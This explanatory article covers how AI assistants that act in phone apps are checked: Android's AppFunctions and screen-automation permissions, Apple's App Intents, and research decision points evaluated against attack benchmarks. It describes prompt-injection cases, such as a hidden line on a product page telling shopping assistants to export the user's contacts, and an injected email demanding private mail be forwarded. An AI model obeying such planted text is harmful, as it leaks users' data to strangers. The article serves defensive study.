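# AI assistants that act on a user's phone: deciding, recording and revoking what they may do

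## What happens when an assistant acts on a phone?

An AI assistant on a phone is a program that takes a request in ordinary language and carries it out, wholly or partly, in the user's other apps. Older voice assistants worked from a fixed menu of commands, such as setting a timer or calling a number. Current ones run on large language models, which work out the steps themselves, so one spoken sentence can lead the assistant to place an order, send a message or change a setting. Deciding which of those steps the assistant may take is a problem of access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what, to which resource and under what conditions. For AI systems that choose their own steps, usually called agents, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the aim as giving enough authority for the task while keeping the work within what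 the user delegated. That is hard on a phone because contacts, messages, payment cards and logged-in accounts are all on the same device.

Suppose Mara asks her phone's assistant to reorder last week's groceries for at most 60 euros and to message Sam when they arrive. The request is ordinary enough. Google's guide for developers, *Android Computer Control*, includes "Reorder the groceries I bought last week" among its examples.

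The assistant first turns Mara's request into a plan. It needs last week's order, today's prices, a basket that comes to 60 euros or less, a checkout, and a way to detect the delivery so it can write to Sam. Her request leaves out some details. If the shop has run out of her usual coffee, for example, the assistant has to find another and change the plan partway through. Suppose it passes the search of the shop's catalogue to a sub-agent, a second AI system that runs in the cloud and takes over part of the task. The sub-agent reads product pages and sends back candidates. The assistant chooses among them and proposes an action, which is to put eleven items in the basket of the shop's app. The shop's app is the target app, meaning the app in which the action takes effect.

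At this point the language model has only proposed an action by producing text, such as a function name with some values or a place on the screen to tap. Mara's basket doesn't change until other software carries out the proposal, so a check can run before then.

In security engineering, a principal is any person or program in whose name an action can happen. The errand has at least three principals: Mara, the assistant and the sub-agent. Mara is the initiating principal because her request started the chain.

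### Three routes into an app

The tidiest way for an assistant to act on a phone is through a structured function call, in which it calls a named function that the app's developer has exposed and supplies arguments of fixed types. Android supports this through AppFunctions on phones with Android 16 or later. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* includes a sample function that takes a list of text entries, adds them to a shopping list and returns the updated list. When a developer builds such an app, a software library writes a file describing every exposed function, and Android indexes that file. The assistant queries the index, reads the descriptions, picks a function and fills in the arguments. In an example from InfoQ (2026), a user asks Gemini, Google's assistant, for pictures of a cat from Samsung Gallery, and Gemini fetches the photos and shows them in its own window. Apple's counterpart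 to AppFunctions is App Intents.

Most apps expose no such functions, but the assistant can still operate them through screen automation, which means reading the app's screen and simulating taps and typing. Google's framework for this, Computer Control, opens the target app on a virtual display in the background. The assistant takes a screenshot, infers the next step, sends a tap, a swipe or some text, and then takes another screenshot. According to Google, one session can cover up to six apps, one after another, and the phone runs only one session at a time. The user can watch in a live view or take over at any point, and Google (2026) designed Gemini to alert the user before a sensitive step such as a purchase. Screen automation is attractive because it needs no work from the app's developer, but it carries much less information than a function call does. The shop's app receives only a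 tap at some position, and the same tap may add a carton of milk or place the order, depending on what the screen shows.

In the remaining route, the assistant's cloud service connects directly to the shop's servers, without using the app on Mara's phone. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* recommends this to developers as a complement to AppFunctions, through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. Gemini already connects to Gmail, Google Photos, Spotify and Canva through such back-end links, which Google calls connectors.

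One errand can use all of these methods. Google expects agents to consider cloud tools and on-phone functions together, so Mara's assistant might search with a cloud tool, fill the basket by tapping and message Sam with a function call. A check on function calls alone would miss the search and the taps. A component on the phone cannot intercept an action that never passes through the phone, unless the cloud service first sends that component a request.

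### What assistants can do in late 2026

Screen automation has moved fastest. Gemini's version started in March 2026 with six apps for rides, food delivery and coffee, first on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones and later on Google's Pixel 10. By 12 November, Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, counted 114 supported apps on the stable release of Android 17 and 20 more in a test version, though two of the listed apps, Microsoft Word and Outlook, do not yet work. Siddiqui asked for a meal through the Indian delivery app Zomato, and Gemini found the restaurant, the dish and the right portion size, filled the basket and left the payment to him. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, had it add groceries on one app and repeat a weeks-old coffee order on another. Both worked after "a bit of back-and-forth", and Gemini again stopped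 at the checkout page.

Function calls are further behind, at least for outside developers. Gemini's use of other companies' AppFunctions is in a developer preview, and until a connected app is published, only the testers on its list can use it. On iPhones, function calls came first. Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June, with actions such as drafting an email or editing and sharing a set of photos, and released it as a beta on 14 September, as iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta* (2026) reported. On 3 November Apple let any developer offer Siri AI custom actions. Its announcement, quoted in Tsai's *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (2026), gives placing an order as an example. But this too is a preview, and no app can ship such actions through the App Store until spring, according to Rijo's *Apple opens Siri AI to all developers* (2026).

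Several assistants work mainly from the cloud. Anthropic's Claude Duet and Meta's Muse each run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre, so Duet keeps working when the phone is off. Grush (2026), in *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026*, found that Duet could enter a destination in Google Maps or log data in Android's health store but could not change the phone's own settings. Duet still had a waiting list. Google also has a cloud agent, and in November it made its most capable Gemini agent free. According to Bonggolto (2026), in *Google just made its best Gemini agent free*, that agent can shop and call businesses, among other things.

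ChatGPT's Android app, by contrast, is mostly limited to conversation. In *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android*, Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026) found text in the app's code that refers to placing calls, reading and sending text messages, controlling music and reading the screen. OpenAI had released none of these features by late November and may never do so.

Mara's phone is best imagined as an Android phone from the near future, with an assistant that can use all three routes. She pays in euros, but Apple left iPhones in the European Union out of Siri AI's launch, and none of the countries Google has named for Gemini's screen automation (the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Japan) uses the euro.

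### Why ordinary app permissions fall short

Apps already need the user's permission to use a phone's camera, contacts or location. The phone records whether the user agreed or refused for each app and resource. This works fairly well for an app with one job. If a torch app requests access to the contacts, the request looks suspicious and the user can refuse it.

An assistant does many different jobs. Mara's assistant has a good reason to read her contacts, since it needs a number to message Sam. Once she agrees, the same permission lets it look up Sam or copy all four hundred entries for a stranger. Both actions involve the same app and resource, but they differ in whether they serve Mara's request, which an ordinary permission does not record.

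Zhou and Zhang trace the difficulty to the way agents work. In conventional software, the programmer fixes in advance which component calls which. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so when the user makes a request, nobody can list the permissions the agent will need, and two plans for the same goal may expose quite different data. Permission at one boundary also doesn't carry over to the next, because access to a document need not include authority to send it anywhere. Mara may change her mind in the hours or days between asking for a message to Sam and the time it is due, and the sub-agent may still be searching after the assistant has dropped that part of the plan. A completed task doesn't show that the assistant behaved well, since the groceries can arrive, at 58 euros, even if it did something along the way that Mara would never have allowed.

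A confused deputy is a program that someone misleads into using its authority for them. The name comes from a short 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write files in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. A user who had no right to access those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because it checked only whether the compiler could write there, not on whose behalf it was writing.

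Language models are deputies that are unusually easy to confuse, because they receive the user's request, the contents of web pages and the results of earlier steps as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text in a page, message or file that an assistant wrongly treats as an instruction. In Mara's case, the text is on the product page for a brand of coffee. Below the description, in type few shoppers would notice, someone with no access to Mara's contacts has planted a line telling AI shopping assistants to send the customer's contacts to a given address to confirm a discount. The sub-agent copies the line into its results. The assistant, which does have access to Mara's contacts, reads the results, treats the line as part of its task and proposes to export the contacts.

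Zhou and Zhang point out that information can influence a decision without granting authority. The assistant should use the coffee price on the product page, but nothing written there can authorise the release of Mara's contacts. This distinction is more useful than trying to spot every malicious sentence, because a check can establish that nobody entitled to ask for the export has asked for it, without recognising the planted line as an attack. The check would do less against false information about the coffee, because a purchase based on it, within 60 euros and from the right shop, is still within the authority Mara gave.

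### Deciding and enforcing

Access control has long split such a check into two jobs. A policy decision point decides whether a proposed action is allowed, and on what conditions. A policy enforcement point intercepts the action, requests that decision and enforces it. Both terms come from network engineering. In a framework that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2000, routers consult a policy server before reserving capacity for a stream of traffic. XACML, a standard for writing and evaluating access rules that the industry consortium OASIS adopted in 2003, applied the same division to company software. XACML decisions can also include obligations, which are conditions the enforcement point must fulfil, such as writing a record.

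The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then built its 2020 guide to "zero trust" security, SP 800-207, around the decision point and the enforcement point. Under zero trust, the system judges each request on its merits and gives no extra trust to those from inside the company's network. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by opening or closing the connection. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, extend the scheme to AI agents by moving the enforcement point to the tool call, the moment at which an agent tries to do something. They call this action control. Access control, as they define it, covers only which data a system may reach, while action control also covers what it may infer, which tools it may use and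 what it may do with them.

On Mara's phone, the process would start when the assistant proposes to put eleven items in the shop's basket. The enforcement point holds the proposal and sends the decision point a description of which program is making the request, on whose behalf, and which app, function and values it involves. The decision point checks this description against Mara's rules and her grants, which are the recorded permissions she has given the assistant, each with limits such as an app, a kind of action, an amount or a period. It returns a yes, a no, or a yes with an obligation, perhaps to confirm with Mara first. The enforcement point acts on the answer, and the shop's app receives nothing unless the answer is yes. The proposal to export the contacts goes through the same steps. The decision point returns a no because, although the assistant has permission to read contacts,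 nothing Mara has asked for or agreed to covers sending them to a stranger.

One component may do both jobs on a phone, but keeping them distinct still helps because actions on the three routes must be intercepted in different places, while Mara has only one set of wishes. The operating system can hold a function call that passes through it. For screen automation, the natural place to intercept an action is the framework that simulates the taps. Android and iOS already make some checks of their own along these paths. Both places can be user-side, meaning that the component runs on Mara's device and applies her rules, whoever built it. The cloud route has no such place unless the company running the service provides one. Mara's sub-agent read the coffee page in the cloud, so software on her phone cannot stop the planted instruction until the assistant proposes to read out the contacts.

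## What do today's phones check before an assistant acts?

Android and iOS both run some checks before an assistant's action reaches an app. Android checks function calls and screen automation separately, with a different permission and a different question to the user for each. iOS leaves much of the checking to the developer of the target app.

### Function calls on Android

*AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, a chapter of an unofficial book on Android's source code, describes what happens when Mara's assistant calls a function in the shop's app. The call goes first to the system server, a privileged process that runs Android's core services. Android adds the assistant's package name (the unique identifier of an installed app), the user profile and the time to the request. The system server then checks whether this assistant may call this app. If it may, the system server connects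 to the shop's app, passes on the function's name and arguments, and later returns the result. The assistant can't skip these steps, because the shop's app accepts calls only from the system server and returns an error to any other caller. The system server is therefore both the decision point and the enforcement point.

The assistant first needs a permission called EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS. In the copy of Android's source code that e Foundation keeps for its own version, this permission has the protection level "normal", so Android grants it at installation without asking the user. According to the same passage, the app must also be on an allowlist on the device, and the user can approve or disapprove its use of functions. Adesina's *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTION permission*, an earlier code change, reserved the permission for privileged system apps. Google's official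 overview, *android.app.appfunctions*, still describes the callers as "trusted, system-privileged applications", so the looser rule may not have let in many other apps yet.

The allowlist is the more important check because it determines which of Gemini's rivals can use AppFunctions at all. A separate configuration service can change the list without a new version of Android, and a second list can add assistants on a particular phone. An assistant on neither list can't ask the user for access or look up which functions other apps offer. *Update AppSearch visibility for EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission* (MingWei, 2025) hid those functions from callers that Android doesn't recognise as valid agents.

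If an assistant is on the list, Android looks up the record for that assistant and the target app. The record consists of five flags whose values are powers of two, so a single number can hold any combination of them.

| Flag | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-granted | 1 | The system gave access in advance |
| Other-granted | 2 | A developer tool or another mechanism gave access |
| Other-denied | 4 | A developer tool removed access, or the assistant gave it up |
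| User-granted | 8 | The user agreed on screen |
| User-denied | 16 | The user refused on screen |

A record of 17, for instance, means that the system gave access in advance and the user refused it. The chapter's flowchart leaves out this case, but according to Google's official reference, *AppFunctionManager*, users can block access that Android granted automatically. An assistant can give up its own access. Any other change to the flags requires a separate management permission, as e Foundation's copy of the code confirms.

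Pre-granted access matters most to Mara because nobody has asked her about it. Google has started to phase it out. Developers can now declare, in the file that describes an app to Android, that the app supports user control. Android no longer gives assistants "always allow" access to such an app at installation. If the developer declares nothing, Android keeps access at "always allow" for compatibility until the user restricts or blocks it in the settings. Google plans to ignore the declaration in a future release, presumably because every app will then be under user control. Until then, if the shop hasn't updated its app, Mara's assistant can fill the basket by function call on its first day, and she can only prevent this if she knows the setting exists.

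This change is recent. Google's *Class android.app.appfunctions.AppFunctionManager* (2026), a list of changes from 28 August, places it in version 37.2 of Android's programming interface. That version appears to have reached Pixel phones with Android 17 QPR2, a quarterly update that includes a minor release of the interface (Google, 2026). Bonggolto's *Android 17 QPR2 is here* (2026) reported the stable release on 10 November.

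Version 37.2 also added sessions, which Google's *AppInteractionSession* describes as a way to keep track of the user's consent during one conversation with an assistant. The assistant requests a session and names the target apps. If Android requires consent, it supplies a consent screen for the assistant to open. The assistant can then make function calls within the session, and it doesn't need to ask again if it returns to the same app. The session ends when the assistant closes it or it reaches a maximum length, which Google doesn't specify.

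An assistant requesting a session can specify little about what the user wants. Besides the target apps, Google's *AppInteractionSession.CreateParams.Builder* provides a single free-form field for "additional metadata". An assistant could write "groceries, at most 60 euros" there, but Google assigns no meaning to the contents, so the note wouldn't limit anything. The new settings screens also deal with whole apps. Those described in Google's *AppInteractionManager* list the apps an assistant can reach, the assistants that can reach an app, or the access of one assistant to one app. The "Agents" page that Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) found in a test version may be one of them, since its description refers to agents that can reach information or act within apps. If an app can both read and send messages, none of these screens lets the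 user allow one without the other.

The target app has less control over which assistants can use it than it once had. In an early design for Android 16, Android Authority reported, an app could limit its functions to callers with a special "trusted" permission. From Android 17, the app can no longer identify the caller, because Android leaves the caller's name blank and withholds its signature. Google had already advised developers to treat all callers alike, so that functions behave predictably. The shop can still switch a function off, which blocks every assistant, and an employer's policy on a work phone can also block a call. But the shop can't check whether Mara's assistant in particular is trustworthy, so it has to rely on Android's checks.

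### Screen automation on Android

Computer Control requires a stricter, privileged permission called ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL. Google describes the framework as one for assistants that the phone's manufacturer has preloaded. If Mara downloads an assistant from an app store, it can't obtain this permission, even if she wants to grant it.

The preloaded assistant then requests a session for up to six apps. Android refuses if the phone is locked, if another session is already running, or if the user doesn't approve, according to the error codes in e Foundation's copy of the source. According to Google's guide, Android itself shows the approval dialog when the framework first tries to work with a target app, and the assistant can't suppress it. How often the dialog returns seems to depend on a setting. In a test version of Android 16 on the Pixel 10, 9to5Google found a "Screen automation" page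 that offered "Always allow", "Ask every time" (the default) and "Don't allow". The Google app, which runs Gemini, was the only assistant on the page.

Once Mara agrees, Android opens the shop's app on its virtual display. e Foundation's *Move the core computer control logic to system server* records that the system server now creates and manages the virtual device, while the assistant gets only an interface with a limited set of operations. A faulty or compromised assistant therefore has fewer ways to act outside the session.

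How far the session itself extends depends on a policy for which apps may open on the virtual display. Ramin, in *Implement ComputerControl Activity policy*, sets out three versions:

- With no policy, the assistant can open everything except Android's permission controller, the component that shows permission dialogs. Even the loosest version thus keeps the assistant from tapping "Allow" on its own requests.
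- The relaxed policy admits the apps named in the request and any app without an icon in the launcher.
- The strict policy admits only the named apps.

The code change doesn't settle whether phones ship with the strict or the relaxed policy. Shopping apps often hand part of a purchase to another component, such as a browser window or a payment service. The relaxed policy allows some of these hand-offs, so the assistant can complete more errands. The strict policy prevents a planted instruction on a product page from sending the assistant from the shop into Mara's banking app, unless the banking app was already in the session.

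Android makes no further checks once the assistant is inside a permitted app. The shop's app runs with Mara's existing login, saved address and payment card, and the assistant can tap anything that appears. The assistant can hand control back to Mara, which Google's guide suggests for confirming a transaction. But the guide relies on the assistant to recognize that it has reached a checkout, because Android passes on taps without checking what they will do.

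### Google's safeguards for Gemini

Google promises more for Gemini than Android itself guarantees. According to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, Gemini starts automating a task only when the user tells it to, works only in apps the user has allowed, and asks for confirmation before buying anything. If the user moves to another app while Gemini is working, a notification chip that she can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen.

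Android supports the limit on apps most directly, through the session and its dialog. Its support for the promise that Gemini starts only on command is weaker. Android checks that the program requesting a session has the right permission, but the documented request contains no proof that a person asked for the task. An unexpected dialog would alert Mara if she keeps "Ask every time". If she has chosen "Always allow", she relies on Gemini to start only on command, and the notification chip warns her only once work has begun.

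The evidence that assistants ask for confirmation before purchases comes only from Gemini. Google says Gemini "is designed to require user confirmation", while McCullough (2026), in *The Intelligent OS*, wrote that Google had designed it to "alert" users before sensitive tasks. An alert is weaker, because a purchase can go ahead even if nobody reads it. Reviewers have seen Gemini stop for confirmation at the checkout of several shopping and delivery apps, but only on ordinary errands where nobody was trying to mislead it.

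*Android's Agentic Future* doesn't explain how Google built the safeguard, which determines whether it would withstand an attack. If the same language model both reads the product pages and recognises purchases, text planted on a page could make it buy something without asking the user. A separate program that detected purchases would be harder to fool. Google says it is adding defences against prompt injection to Android, similar to those in its Chrome browser, but doesn't say what they will check.

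Google also chose which apps Gemini can automate, so far a little over a hundred. Computer Control has no such list. According to Google's guide, an assistant "may choose to limit" the apps it automates. A phone maker could preload another assistant with a longer list and no purchase confirmation, and that assistant would still pass Android's documented checks.

### Apple's App Intents

Apple's App Intents framework relies more on the target app. Siri, the Shortcuts app and other parts of the system run the functions that developers expose. A developer can attach two safeguards to each function, and Apple has documented both since it introduced the framework in 2022.

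One check is an authentication policy, which iOS enforces before the function runs. The developer chooses whether the function may run while the device is locked, requires an authenticated user, or requires the user to have unlocked the specific device it runs on. A grocery app might let anyone near the phone add milk to a list but require an unlocked phone to place an order. The policy protects Mara against a stranger who picks up her phone and talks to Siri. It does little to stop a confused assistant, since she will usually have unlocked the phone herself, and her face or passcode doesn't show that she wanted this particular order.

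The other safeguard is a confirmation request. The app's code can pause partway through a function while the system shows the user details of the action and a button for ordering, paying or sending. If the user declines, the function stops with an error before running the remaining steps. Mara can learn much more from this request than from Android's session dialog, which appears before the assistant has chosen anything. The shop's app can wait until the basket is full and then show eleven items, a total of 58 euros and the delivery address. These figures come from the shop, so they are right even if the assistant has misunderstood the task.

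But the developer decides whether to include this step. A shop that earns money from every order may want as few interruptions as possible, and a small developer may not think of it. The shop's app also doesn't have Mara's 60-euro limit unless the assistant passes it on. Otherwise the app can show her the total, but she has to compare it with her limit herself.

### Assistants with ordinary app permissions

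An assistant that is not on Android's allowlist and has no deal with a phone maker works with the same permissions as any other app. It can have the phone open another app with some details filled in, such as a map with a destination, and the user normally completes the action. It can also request access to contacts or the calendar.

Android offers such an assistant one much more powerful option, the accessibility service. Google created this feature for software that helps people with disabilities, for example by reading the screen aloud. Once enabled, an accessibility service can read what other apps display and can tap and type in them. Google Play's rules limit which apps may use the feature, and Android shows a warning before the user switches it on. After that there is no session, six-app limit or separate display, and Android doesn't ask about each app the assistant enters. An assistant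 that can't use Computer Control may therefore get wider access with weaker checks, if its developer can get past the store's rules and the user proceeds despite the warning.

iOS has no comparable route for outside apps. It keeps each app in its own sandbox, so a downloaded assistant can't tap through the shop's app at all. That makes the assistant less useful, but in one case Mara gets a better check because of it. When an ordinary iPhone app wants to send a text message, iOS shows the message in a system window and only the user can press send. She sees the recipient and the exact words, and the operating system enforces the confirmation, whatever the assistant intended.

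### What the checks leave open

Android checks which assistant is acting and which app it is acting in. A game that Mara downloaded therefore can't call the shop's functions, and a session for the shop doesn't let an assistant use her bank. But Android identifies the assistant only by its package name, so a request arrives under that name even if the sub-agent in the cloud chose the action.

Android doesn't check an action's arguments, such as the recipient and text of a message. Suppose Mara has let her assistant use her messaging app so that it can write to Sam. The planted line on the coffee page then leads it to send her four hundred contacts to a stranger through the same app. If both messages go out as function calls, both pass, because Android checks only that the assistant is approved, the app is permitted and the function is enabled. If both fall within one session, Mara doesn't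 see a second dialog. The system server passes the recipient and text to the messaging app, so Google could add a finer check at that point without changing how the call is routed. With screen automation, Android has much less information to check.

These checks also don't establish the purpose of an action. The assistant can attach a note to a function call that records whether a user's query or a schedule triggered it. Android keeps this note for its history, but the access rules don't depend on it. Android has no record of Mara's errand, so it can't tell that the message to Sam belongs to the errand and the message to the stranger doesn't.

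No component described here tracks total spending across actions. If the assistant splits the groceries into three orders of 25 euros from three shops, the third order brings the total to 75 euros, which exceeds Mara's limit of 60. Each shop receives only one modest order, and Android detects only three permitted apps in one session. Gemini would stop for confirmation at each checkout and show Mara 25 euros, so she would notice the problem only if she remembered the first two orders.

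## How does a decision point judge a proposed action?

To close the gaps in Android's checks, a decision point needs the arguments of each action, the task it belongs to and how much the task has already cost. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 use this information. They base decisions on largely the same factors but take their rules from different sources.

### The decision as a function

Given the same rules and the same inputs, a decision point should always return the same result, so the decision has the form of a mathematical function:

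*decide* (initiating principal, actor, action with exact arguments, target, task, source of the instruction, running totals) → (answer, obligations)

When the assistant proposes to check out, the initiating principal is Mara and the actor is the assistant. The action is "place order", and its arguments are the eleven items, the total of 54.00 euros and Mara's address. The target is the shop's app. The task is the recorded errand, with its 60-euro limit and one message to Sam. The source is whatever led to the proposal, such as Mara's request, a schedule she set up or a line on a product page. The running totals include the amount spent on the errand so far, so an order that would pass now can fail later if more has been spent by then.

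The decision point returns "allow", "deny" or "ask the user", and each can carry obligations. An "allow" might expire after five minutes, a "deny" might have to be logged with its reason, and an "ask" might require the phone to show the exact total.

*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) puts most of these inputs in a message from the enforcement point to the decision point. The message contains the kind of action, its parameters, its cost, the time and a unique number, which ensures that a repeated request gets the original answer and not a second permission. The decision point replies with one of six verdicts and one reason from a fixed list, such as an exhausted budget. Three of the verdicts correspond to allow, deny and ask, and the others cover rehearsals, harmless reads and repeated requests.

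AADP is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The September 2026 version expires on 5 March 2027. AADP and the related drafts it cites on agent identity and delegation are individual proposals, not standards.

The source of the instruction is the hardest input to trust. AADP has a field for it, but the software making the request fills that field in. Saha therefore does not allow the field to change the verdict, since any caller could otherwise gain authority by claiming that the user had asked. The source can count only if an authenticated channel establishes it, perhaps one that carries only what Mara typed or said. The decision point likewise records the assistant's stated reason for an action, which a language model usually writes, but never treats it as grounds for approval.

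*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) defines authority by effects instead of functions. Mara's grant would contain effects such as "spend at most 60 euros at this shop" and "tell Sam that the groceries have arrived". For each proposed call, a signed description lists everything the call could cause with those arguments. The decision point allows the call only if the grant covers every effect on the list, the obligations are met, the data may go to its intended recipient and the running totals would stay within their limits. It refuses any call that has no description.

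Wei and Xiong prove that under these rules text on a web page can't widen the assistant's authority. The text can change which call the assistant proposes and its arguments, but the decision point checks the call it receives against a grant that the page can't edit, and allows only calls within that grant. The proof assumes that the descriptions of effects are true, and Wei and Xiong have not measured how the model performs in a deployed system.

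### Default denial and the order of rules

Mara can list what her errand needs far more easily than she can list everything that could go wrong with it. The designs therefore start from default denial, which means refusing any action unless a rule allows it.

Several rules may apply to one action and conflict. XACML lets policy writers choose how to combine them, for example by letting any permission or any denial win. For an assistant, letting denials win is safer, because one overly permissive rule then can't override the others. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) allows an action only if six conditions all hold, and in the check against the declared task, explicit prohibitions override every permission.

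The order of the checks also matters. In AADP, a global stop switch comes before the rule lookup, so no rule can override the switch. The decision point denies any action of an unknown kind. It must also check the arguments against their limits before it asks the user anything. If Mara's rules forbid deliveries to other addresses, it should not ask her to approve one, because she would waste her attention on the request or, worse, assume that her tap had changed the rule.

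Under another of Saha's rules, the phone must ask the user before taking an action that nobody can undo. A purchase counts as one, because the shop decides whether to accept a cancellation, and Saha advises against calling an action reversible when undoing it depends on an outside party. The rule fits messages less well. Nobody can unsend the message to Sam, so on a strict reading the phone would have to ask Mara about a message she has just requested. Wei and Xiong require fresh approval when the user issues the grant, so Mara's original request could count as that approval.

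A decision point can allow an action with an obligation attached, such as getting the user's confirmation first. An enforcement point that skips the obligation has no permission to act. Under AADP, an enforcement point that receives an obligation it doesn't recognise must not carry out the action and must report that it made no attempt. Otherwise an outdated component could ignore the request for confirmation and treat the answer as unconditional permission.

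Muruaga applies the same principle to record-keeping. The decision point checks that it can reach the record store and denies the action if it can't, so an attacker can't disable the log and then act unobserved. The drawback is that a full disk could block Mara's grocery order.

Some obligations, such as reporting the result, are due only after the action, so they can't block it. Saha handles these by having the decision point save the permission before sending it. If the phone crashes halfway, the record shows a permission without a result, and someone can investigate.

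### Temporary permissions for one task

*Who Grants the Agent Power?* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentSentry, a system for phones that attaches permissions to the user's task rather than to the assistant. In the paper's example, a user tells the assistant to register for an app and fetch the verification code from her email. The Task Interpreter turns this request into a structured description, and a second component builds a short-lived policy from predefined templates. The policy lets the assistant read mail from the app's own domain.

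Each rule in the policy allows or denies a combination of agent, resource, operation and context. The resource can be as narrow as "email from this sender". The decision point permits an action only if a matching rule allows it. The context ties each rule to one task, so the permissions end when the task does.

Cai and colleagues tried this once, on an Android emulator. They put a line in the verification email telling the assistant to send the user's private emails to an attacker. The assistant followed the instruction when AgentSentry was absent. When AgentSentry was running, the assistant read the code and finished the registration, but its attempt to send mail failed because no rule allowed it. The three-page paper reports no success rates, no count of legitimate tasks that the system blocked, and no test of how often the Task Interpreter misinterprets a request.

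The demonstration is also an easy case, because registering for an app requires no outgoing mail. Mara's errand does require a message, so her policy must allow sending to Sam but nothing broader. It must also stay in force until the groceries arrive, perhaps the next day. If she has two contacts called Sam and the Task Interpreter picks the wrong one, the decision point will enforce a policy that allows messages to the wrong person.

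### Rules prepared for each app

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, a system in which developers write the rules when they build an app. It covers agents that use function calls, typed commands or the screen. For every app, a file lists the functions an agent can trigger and puts each into one of three classes. Normal functions, such as reading the time, are harmless. Dangerous functions, such as resetting the device, always need the user's authorisation. Conditional functions, which take most of the work, are safe only in some circumstances.

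For each conditional function, the file lists the purposes a user might have, with separate rules for each. If the purpose is to write and send a new email, the user must have named the recipients and the text must be final. If the purpose is to reply automatically, the original message must not be spam and the reply must not contain sensitive information. A rule compares a current value with a constant or with another value, so a shop's file could require that the order total not exceed the amount in the user's request.

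When Mara speaks, her request goes simultaneously to the assistant and a separate language model inside CSAgent. That model selects the matching purposes from the developers' lists and extracts values such as 60 euros. Before each function runs, ordinary code compares the values with the rules, and every rule must hold. If one fails, CSAgent can ask the user or give the assistant a hint so that it tries another way. The planted request for Mara's contacts matches no purpose in her errand, so it would fail, though CSAgent might ask her about it instead of silently refusing.

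Gong and colleagues compared CSAgent with an agent that uses a language model to write its rules during the task, before each action. The figures are the shares of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | How the agent acts | No protection | Rules written during the task | CSAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Function calls | 47.18% | 4.82% | 1.97% |
| AgentBench | Typed commands | Not reported | 1.00% | 0.11% |
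| AndroidWorld | Phone screen | Not reported | 5.09% | 1.21% |

CSAgent's headline figure of 99.36% of attacks blocked comes from a geometric mean of the attack success rates in three tests, which gives extra weight to the very low AgentBench result. The ordinary average is about 1.1%, so the conclusion hardly changes. The tests differ in difficulty, though. AgentDojo contains real prompt injections. For the other two, Gong and colleagues paired user requests with actions that didn't fit them and counted how many CSAgent caught, which is weaker evidence of how it would handle a determined attacker.

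CSAgent also stopped a good deal of legitimate work. Under attack, the unprotected agent finished 53.75% of the AgentDojo tasks and the protected one 35.48%. On the tasks set in a workplace chat app, the share fell from about 65% to 18%. This was mainly because Gong and colleagues classed web pages and email as untrusted, so CSAgent held back actions that depended on them, and the test counted each of these as a failure. On a real phone, the user could approve some of these actions, which would allow more tasks to be finished but require the user to answer more questions. The added delay averaged 6.83% across the three tests but reached 48.46% on AgentDojo.

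### Six conditions and a ban on combinations

Neither of these systems deals well with harm that arises only from several actions together. Reading a contact is fine and sending a message is fine, but doing both can leak an address book. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, make the point with payments: a company may let one employee draft a payment or approve it, but not both in the same workflow. Muruaga builds a decision point around this problem. The system keeps a history of each session and tests every new action against six conditions:

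1. The actor is a known member of the chain that starts with the user.
2. The action falls within the actor's permissions, creates no forbidden combination with earlier actions, and stays within the budgets.
3. The request belongs to this task, this version of the policy and these parameters, so nobody can reuse it in another session.
4. If the action's impact is high, a valid approval exists. The impact is a weighted sum of how irreversible the action is, how far its effects reach and how sensitive the data are.
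5. The store for records is reachable.
6. The action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

The sixth condition departs from default denial. If nobody has declared a task, Muruaga's system skips that test and relies on the other five.

The budgets limit the number of hand-overs, the total reach of possible damage, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of domains and the amount of computing. None of these six limits is a sum of money. Muruaga's system could limit Mara's assistant to one purchase but not to spending 60 euros, because it classifies actions by type and leaves the values of their arguments, such as the price, to other checks.

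The ban on combinations uses a list of forbidden pairs, such as "read private data" and "send outside". If a leak requires both actions, the decision point denies whichever comes second because it finds the first in the session's history, so the leak can't happen in either order. Muruaga proves this for every harmful outcome that requires both actions in some pair on the list, provided the system handles requests one at a time. An attacker might evade a pair by first copying the data into a document and sharing the document internally, so the list can also ban longer sequences.

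Muruaga tested the system on 3,154 cases, some of which overlap. In InjecAgent, a public set of prompt injections, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of these attempts succeeded, so the guarantee depends heavily on whoever writes the list. Of the 510 attacks that cause direct harm, 60.4% got through even with the full list, because most need only one permitted action with bad arguments.

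For AgentDojo, Muruaga assumed that the attacker already controlled the model and inserted the harmful call directly into the agent's run. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without protection, depending on the category, and in none with it. Protection reduced the success rate from 38.6% to 4.0% for attempts to delete things, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attempts to manipulate records, such as calendar entries. In separate runs that measured normal work, protection reduced the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated user could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused them.

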